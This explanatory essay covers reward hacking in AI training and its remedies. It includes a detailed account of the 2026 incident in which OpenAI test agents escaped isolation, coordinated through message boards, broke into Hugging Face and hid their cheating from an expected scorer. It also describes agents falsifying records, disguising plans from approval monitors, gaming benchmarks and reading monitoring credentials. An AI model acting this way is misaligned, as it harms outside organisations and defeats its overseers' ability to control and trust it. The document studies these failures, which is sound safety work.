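If the result holds at lower doses, closing a loophole in a training environment also makes a coding agent less likely to look for loopholes elsewhere. Environment repair during training would then also be a form of objective repair. Sims's swimmers stopped exploiting the physics when he corrected it, and they could never have left the simulator. A coding agent, however, carries its habits from training into other people's systems, which its developers cannot edit.

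Once a model has learned to exploit a reward, patching the environment does not remove the habit, at least not immediately. Anthropic had to throw away three days of training in February for that reason.

### Telling the model that cheating is allowed

An earlier study by Anthropic researchers suggests why cheating might spread to other behaviour. According to *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, a post by thezvi, the researchers gave a model hints about how to hack its rewards and then trained it in real Anthropic coding environments. The model learned to hack, as they expected, but at the same point in training it also began to consider malicious goals and cooperate with bad actors. *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), another summary of the study, lists sabotaging safety research, disrupting monitoring and framing colleagues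 among the model's behaviours.

The researchers tried a remedy called inoculation prompting, in which they presented reward hacking during training as acceptable or even desirable. The model still learned to hack, but it no longer developed the other bad behaviour.

This is probably because what a model learns from being rewarded for cheating depends on its instructions. If they forbid cheating, training strengthens a tendency to break rules, whereas if they allow it, training strengthens only a tendency to use what the instructions allow.

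Unlike most repairs in this area, inoculation prompting doesn't require developers to know the loophole. A general statement that exploiting the grader is acceptable could cover exploits that nobody has found. But the technique doesn't fix the reward. A model that gets full marks by cheating on a coding problem does not learn to solve it, and developers would still have to rely on the model not to cheat when a customer's instructions don't mention cheating. Inoculation prompting makes most sense as a precaution alongside patching.

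### Penalties from monitors

Developers can also reduce the reward when a monitor detects hacking during training. Wong and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-4B, a small language model, with tasks that included programming problems whose tests the model could bypass.

The experiments used two kinds of monitor. One was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, trained on examples from other kinds of task. The other was a judge, a much larger language model that read each answer and scored it for signs of hacking. Each experiment was repeated ten times. With a simple penalty for flagged answers, most runs still ended in hacking with either monitor.

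The monitors had looked accurate before training. To test how much accuracy mattered, Wong and colleagues simulated monitors that gave the correct verdict except for random errors in 10 or 30 percent of cases. These did as well as the real monitors or better, even where the real ones had been more accurate before training. A model can't learn to exploit random errors, but it can learn to exploit a real monitor's errors because they recur on the same kind of answer.

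They estimated that with a monitor that is right 90 percent of the time, hacking earned an average reward of 0.8, while trying to solve the problem earned about 1.25, assuming the model solves about 35 percent of the problems. If it solved about 20 percent, the two would earn about the same, and below that rate hacking would earn more despite the penalty. This is another reason to include problems that the model can solve.

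Penalties from a monitor can also teach a model to hide its hacking instead of stopping, so OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) recommends against strong training pressure on a model's written reasoning.

Better-designed monitors worked better. Wong and colleagues trained a probe on hacked answers from three earlier runs in the same environment, and it suppressed hacking in repeats of those runs and in seven new ones. Developers can use this method only after they have let the hack happen and recognized it, and the cap on hacking features in *IR3* has the same limitation. Wong and colleagues also applied what they had learned to two other tasks, in which the model earned reward for agreeing with patients' wrong diagnoses or for adding invented facts to biographies. Some of the new designs brought hacking back down to its level before training.

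*From Rebound to Remedy* used a signal that needs no examples of hacking. The experimenters wrote 80 pairs of sentences on everyday subjects, where one sentence in each pair described taking an illegitimate shortcut and the other did not. The average difference in the model's internal activity between the two, computed from 60 of the pairs, gave them a "shortcut" direction. Cheating attempts scored much higher along this direction than honest ones. During training, they reduced the reward of each attempt by

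$$\alpha \cdot \max(z_i, 0)$$

where $z_i$ is the number of standard deviations by which attempt $i$ exceeds the average shortcut score for its problem. They set $\alpha$ to 2, so an attempt 1.5 standard deviations above average lost 3 points, as much as passing the tests was worth. Attempts below the average received no bonus, so the model could not gain by pushing its score down further.

They report that this suppressed hacking more robustly than correcting the model's internal activity while it wrote. That seems to conflict with the failure of Wong and colleagues' first probe, which also learned from other kinds of task. The models and the form of the penalty differed, so it is hard to tell which result would hold for a large model.

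### Restricting what training can change

In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) restrict how training can change the model, without changing the reward. A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, which are millions or billions of numbers, and each training step shifts them in some direction. They noticed that the main direction of change stayed fairly constant in a run without reward hacking and turned much more in a run with it.

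The method first takes a few training steps on clean examples and records the main directions in which the parameters move. In the reinforcement learning that follows, it keeps only the part of each step that lies along those trusted directions, and gives more weight to the directions that mattered most in the clean steps. For example, if the only trusted direction were east, a step of 3 units east and 4 north would become a step of 3 units east.

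They tested this on a 3-billion-parameter model, using mathematics problems that contained a loophole. With ordinary training, the model began exploiting the loophole within about 50 steps. The table shows its true reward, measured with the loophole removed. An epoch is one pass through the training problems.

| Training method | Best true reward | After 1 epoch | After 2 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
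| Ordinary | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| One trusted direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Five trusted directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Ten trusted directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

The restriction kept the model's real ability from collapsing. It may prevent hacking or only postpone it, since the versions with five and ten directions stayed free of hacking for only about the first 200 steps. Deng and colleagues call the work preliminary, and it covers one small model and one loophole. Like Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty for moving away from a trusted policy, the restriction needs something trustworthy to start from. Worked solutions can serve for a mathematics problem, but clean examples would be much harder to collect for a task that takes an agent several days.

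### Automated researchers

If human effort limits repair, developers could hand some of the work to AI agents. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tried this with agents based on Claude Opus 4.8. They gave the agents ten known faults of language models to reduce, one at a time, including reward hacking, flattery and deception.

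Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, and used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then tested the model on three to five benchmarks for the fault. For each benchmark $b$ it computed how much of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed:

$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

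The agents' goal was to raise the geometric mean of these fractions. A method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score 0, while one that closed 30 percent on all three would score 0.3. This made it harder to do well by exploiting a single benchmark. Methods that clearly reduced the model's general ability did not count.

For all ten faults, the agents' top method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 experienced safety researchers, who proposed methods for seven of the faults. The agents overtook the best human proposal after 6.4 hours on average. The researchers had up to eight hours each and no chance to test and revise their ideas, so Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, which inflates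 it, just as picking the best policy on a few simulated worlds inflates that policy's score.

Chen and colleagues also found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope that random variation would raise its score. In others, agents built training data that copied the format of a benchmark, or disguised a forbidden plan from the program that approved their proposals. None of these attempts became the method that Chen and colleagues reported for a fault. The monitors that looked for cheating used the same model as the agents and may share its blind spots, so the true number of cheating attempts could be higher.

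In a separate trial closer to commercial use, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training examples for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the best result was 65 percent on a simulated audit of all ten faults, compared with 72 percent for the released model, which had Anthropic's full alignment training.

This partly answers the argument about human effort, because agents can run hundreds of experiments cheaply. People must still notice a fault and build a benchmark for it first. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Coding agents go through this kind of training, and many of them learn to hack during it.

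### How released models compare

Gray Swan (2026), an AI security company, began publishing comparisons of released models in December 2026. In its tests for reward hacking, five models from Anthropic and OpenAI had the lowest rates, between 0.7 and 9.5 percent. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives figures for individual models over 25 scenarios:

| Model | Developer | Reward hacking rate |
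|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large to be an accident of the tests, but small differences mean much less. With 25 scenarios, a model that hacked every time in one scenario and never in the others would score 4 percent, so the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and the two Claude models could come from a single scenario. Gray Swan's own announcement gives a slightly lower minimum rate than iAfrica's report and names different versions of OpenAI's models, so the two may describe different rounds of testing.

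Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and controls the findings, though it also does private evaluations for AI companies. The tests do not show why the rates differ. The developers with low rates may have repaired their training environments more thoroughly, penalized hacking more effectively, or trained on tasks that resemble the scenarios.

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places in the comparison. Earlier that year, both companies had disclosed that their agents had broken into real computer systems during security tests. Those agents were not the models in the table, and some were running without their usual safeguards. But a hacking rate measures only how often a model cheats, so cheating on a coding exercise counts as much as breaking into a company.

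## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face: a test that reached real systems

The most serious of the break-ins during security tests happened in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI owned the test, the agents and the machines they ran on, and had repaired part of the environment only days earlier.

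The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks that measure whether a model can turn a known weakness in a program into a working attack. The agent must bring back a piece of data, called a flag, to prove it got in. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI says it wanted to see the most its models could do, so it switched off the filters that normally block such work and let some agents reason for far longer than it lets customers' agents reason. For safety, it relied on isolation. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could fetch software packages through a shared service inside OpenAI's network, a copy of JFrog's Artifactory product.

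Agents used this service to leave messages for one another and exploited flaws in it to reach the internet. There they collected login details that Hugging Face users had left exposed. Between 11 and 13 July, they used these details and flaws in Hugging Face's own systems to run commands on 41 of its production servers and download four private code repositories. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's finding that the only customer assets the agents accessed were solutions to ExploitGym and a related test.

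Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that the attackers were its own agents.

### A repair that held for two days

The trouble had begun in May, when an agent in a training run lacked a file it needed and left a note on the shared service asking other agents for it. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through the service, and around then an OpenAI team noticed some of this activity. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about the ExploitGym test, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. A week later, the service went down because the agents had overloaded it, and responders found that somebody had taken administrator control of it.

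OpenAI then repaired the environment by removing the login that all the agents shared, blocking the vulnerable parts of the service and limiting the kinds of request an agent could send. The rebuilt service came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July, and three attempts to reach outside addresses failed later that day. But agents reached a public website at 00:06 on 8 July.

The repair had held for just under 47 hours, but that figure overstates its strength. OpenAI had suspended its cybersecurity tests until 7 July, so the agents that got out had been working for about a day at most.

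OpenAI attributes the new escape to a separate, previously unknown flaw in the same product. The patch seems to have closed the route it was aimed at, but the agents found another. They also set up a new message board within a day. The main research model had trained during the weeks when the first board and the unintended internet access existed, and rebuilding the service could not remove what it had learned. The responders did not yet understand how important the agents' messages were, and they left the test unchanged.

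### The flaws OpenAI could edit

OpenAI later checked its records and found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 percent. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was nearly fifty times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

Some of the 198 tasks are probably impossible, because the weakness named in the task cannot be turned into an attack. Others may only be very hard. ExploitGym's creators had warned that a fraction of the tasks could be impossible for this reason. OpenAI could not simply delete all 198, because a test of maximum ability needs some tasks that no current model can solve, so that a better model can score higher. It would have needed experts to work out which tasks were broken.

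It could also have given agents an acceptable way to stop. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) has a section on "difficult tasks without a safe exit". The proposal to let agents appeal against impossible tasks would provide such an exit.

OpenAI did not have edit rights over the rest of the route:

| Flaw | Who could change it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with no known solution | ExploitGym's creators and OpenAI | OpenAI blocked the whole test on 20 July |
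| Scoring of failed and dishonest attempts | OpenAI | OpenAI announced more training in honesty about failures |
| Shared login and open paths in the network | OpenAI | Repaired in part on 5–6 July, much more widely after 20 July |
| Unknown flaws in Artifactory | JFrog | OpenAI reported them, helped to check the patches and took the service away from the agents |
| Flaws in Hugging Face's servers | Hugging Face | Hugging Face ran its own response |
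| Login details that users had left public | The account holders and the services they used | OpenAI alerted Hugging Face to those it found |

OpenAI could stop using Artifactory, but it could not make everyone on the internet protect their passwords. For the last two rows, its remaining options were containment and objective repair.

### What the agents were after

OpenAI first said, on 21 July, that its models had broken in to get the test's solutions. The iTnews report *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating* describes how that account changed in August.

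The change came mostly from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

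They found that within hours of setting up the board, the agents could produce the correct flag for any task. But after reading the paper that introduced ExploitGym, the agents expected the scorer to check how each of them had obtained its flag and to fail any that had cheated. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI had never built this check, so the flags would have counted. Most of the agents' later work went into making a cheated answer look honest, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

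Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. In about 7 percent of the records, agents falsified some entries, though only in small trials. Greenblatt adds in a short summary of the investigation that the agents, whose target was the automated scorer, rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. He attributes roughly 5 percent of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest mainly to the research model.

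OpenAI set the investigation's scope, which covered 7 to 13 July, and could remove non-public information from the text. The investigators also relied heavily on AI to read the records and, according to iTnews, could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied. But their account fits the agents' written reasoning. It also allows for the simpler motive, since some agents did join the attack to find solutions.

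The agents mainly wanted to fool a check they expected, so they hid their cheating. If they had only wanted answers, storing the answers somewhere safer would have removed most of their reason to break in. The lesson for repair is instead closer to the one about monitors in training.

### Knox's criticism of the scoring

Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors criticised how the test was scored, according to the Romanian news site Financiarul (2026), which summarises a Fortune article of 16 October. An agent that could not solve a task got the same failing mark whether it admitted this or was caught cheating. Knox thinks this was probably one of the reasons for the behaviour.

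The arithmetic is simple. Suppose a solved task earns 1 and a failed one earns 0, and a cheat goes unnoticed with probability $p$. Admitting failure earns 0 and cheating earns $p$ on average, so cheating pays even if it almost never works. If getting caught costs $c$, cheating earns

$$p - (1-p)\,c$$

and pays only when $p > c/(1+c)$. With a penalty of 1, a cheat has to go unnoticed more than half the time to be worth trying. With a penalty of 4, it has to succeed more than 80 percent of the time.

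But a penalty of $c$ also gives an agent that has already cheated more to gain from tampering with the scorer, because the difference in reward between escaping notice and getting caught rises from 1 to $1 + c$. Rewarding an honest admission would avoid this, but it would also reward agents for giving up too early.

Two facts weaken the criticism as an explanation of the July attack. First, the check that would have caught cheats apparently did not exist, so Knox's rule describes the scoring the agents expected. Second, ExploitGym was a test, so its scores presumably did not train the models. The scoring could have influenced the agents only because they had already learned to pursue scores. A penalty for cheating would also have been the same for copying an answer as for breaking into a company, unless somebody had added a separate penalty for harming outsiders.

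### Reward hacks that slipped through training

OpenAI says that it has patched "a vast majority of reward hacks that OpenAI has observed", but that some still get through as its training tasks become more complex and its models more capable. Training runs are so large, and their infrastructure so prone to small faults, that it cannot easily ensure every task has an intended solution. It is also hard to tell reward hacks from legitimate solutions, because developers sometimes want a clever shortcut.

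The claim may well be true, but it covers only the hacks that OpenAI noticed, and the company gives no count. After the incident, OpenAI searched the models' written reasoning from past training and found more hacks. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It obtained the original, copied it and received the full reward. Another had to give a social media post a particular time, which its interface did not allow. It took control of the machine, changed the time and also received a reward.

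Cheating and this kind of probing became more common during training runs that led to the research model. Closing those loopholes would not undo what the model learned from them. Anthropic's experiment with hackable environments suggests that a model that learns such habits can go on to attack other systems.

OpenAI built a new test of how often models try to compromise systems outside their task during ExploitGym. Its most encouraging finding was that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold without further training. This happened in preliminary experiments when a model ran with the software and standing instructions of OpenAI's commercial products. The company credits the ChatGPT setup in one place and the setup of Codex, its coding product, in another.

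OpenAI does not give the underlying rates, and nobody outside the company appears to have checked the result. The experiments also do not separate the effect of the instructions from that of the rest of the setup. Instructions alone do not always work. Infosecurity Magazine's *You Are Not the Target of AI Agents* cites 2025 METR research in which telling a model not to hack its reward had a negligible effect.

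Even a hundredfold reduction might not be enough. About 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched used the message board, and the same reduction would leave about 12. A single agent founded the main board, and a single agent worked out the first way into Hugging Face's servers, which hundreds of others then used. The attack would probably have been smaller with fewer agents to help, but one or two were enough to start it.

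OpenAI could not have left its usual filters on, because they would have blocked the test. Telling the agents to stay inside the test environment would not have blocked it, but it is unclear whether OpenAI did so. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI has not published the instructions it gave the agents.

### OpenAI's remedies

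The remedies in OpenAI's report fall under all three kinds of repair, and several only detect trouble:

| Kind | Measures |
|---|---|
| Environment repair | Patch flaws in its own systems, use its own models to search for more, report flaws in other companies' software |
| Objective repair | Reward models that discourage unsafe behaviour throughout training, more training examples about unauthorised access and harm to outsiders, training in honesty about failures |
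| Containment | Block nearly all outside connections, run risky code in separate virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls, lock away the research model |
| Detection only | Monitor the models' reasoning and actions, page staff at any hour, build tools to halt a test quickly |

The most certain of these was stopping all training and use of the research model and models derived from it, which OpenAI did on 25 July. OpenAI had similarly returned to an earlier GPT-4o after the flattery update, but no customer was using the research model.

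OpenAI says its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is a judgement in hindsight, and an alert does not guarantee action, since staff saw the one on 27 June and let the test continue. The new 30-minute limit for resolving alerts is meant to address this, but it still relies on staff to pause the activity.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing needed for some parts of training. Outside experts told the magazine that the computing for the investigation alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

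### From September to December

OpenAI announced the two-week pause in August. It had also disclosed, on 4 August, that two outside partners testing its models had seen activity go beyond the limits of their tests. On 20 September, one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This time the flaw was in a system OpenAI controlled, and the containment measures announced after July had not prevented the access.

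OpenAI contained the incident and paused the training of its most capable models. At the end of the month it announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, citing safety problems. Reuters, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, wrote that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Better containment does not repair this kind of fault in a model's behaviour.

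Training resumed on 1 October after an 11-day pause. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, a post of 23 October, describes an "offline world" in which models train without the live internet. Before training restarted, the company also had teams of its strongest agents try to break out of the new environment. According to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, they got out of their isolated environments and onto the open internet, and could exchange messages between tasks that were supposed to be separate.

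OpenAI repaired these weaknesses and reported finding no easy route to the internet that an agent could use while hiding from its monitors. The July repair closed one known route, but this time OpenAI looked for other routes before agents in training could find them. It will have to repeat the search for each stronger model, as with any hack agent.

The search also turned up a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web's software uses. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Brotli's developers had fixed the error in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was dangerous, but had not released a new version. They released one after OpenAI contacted them. OpenAI cannot install the update in other people's programs.

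According to the same story, METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that they had found several more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

By then OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. OKdiario's *Los agentes de IA de OpenAI hicieron trampas para aprobar sus pruebas*, a Spanish news report, lists governments and universities among them, and mentions agents that used exposed passwords or left messages for one another on public wiki pages. A notice does not mean that private data leaked, but the organisation that received it may still have something to repair.

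Containment can also limit what models learn. Financiarul cites an anonymous OpenAI security engineer who argues that models may need internet access, hundreds of tools and the freedom to run their own code to learn real tasks. Copies of websites and programs are expensive to build and can differ from the originals, much as a robot simulator differs from the real robot. Customers will also use the finished model on the open internet, so containment during training protects outsiders only until release.

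After release, the model's own behaviour matters more, but it is hard to verify. In roughly 41 to 51 percent of cases in tests by the evaluation company Apollo Research, GPT-6 Astra recognised in its written reasoning that it was being tested. Good behaviour in those cases is weak evidence of how the model behaves when it does not expect a test. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot yet rely on alignment, meaning that its models reliably want to do what people intend.

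OpenAI has turned to safety cases, which it proposed for training in a September paper. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough under stated conditions. Industries such as nuclear power have long used them. For a training run, a developer could argue that the model would not try to cause harm, that it could not escape, or that monitors would catch it in time. If OpenAI cannot rely on the first argument, it has to rely on the other two.

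Those two arguments are strongest when independent. Suppose containment fails in 1 in 100 runs and monitors miss 1 in 10 escapes. If the failures are unrelated, an unnoticed escape happens in 1 in 1,000 runs. If an agent that escapes can also switch off the monitors, it happens in 1 in 100. The second case is realistic. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that on 19 July the agents read 956 secrets in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool.
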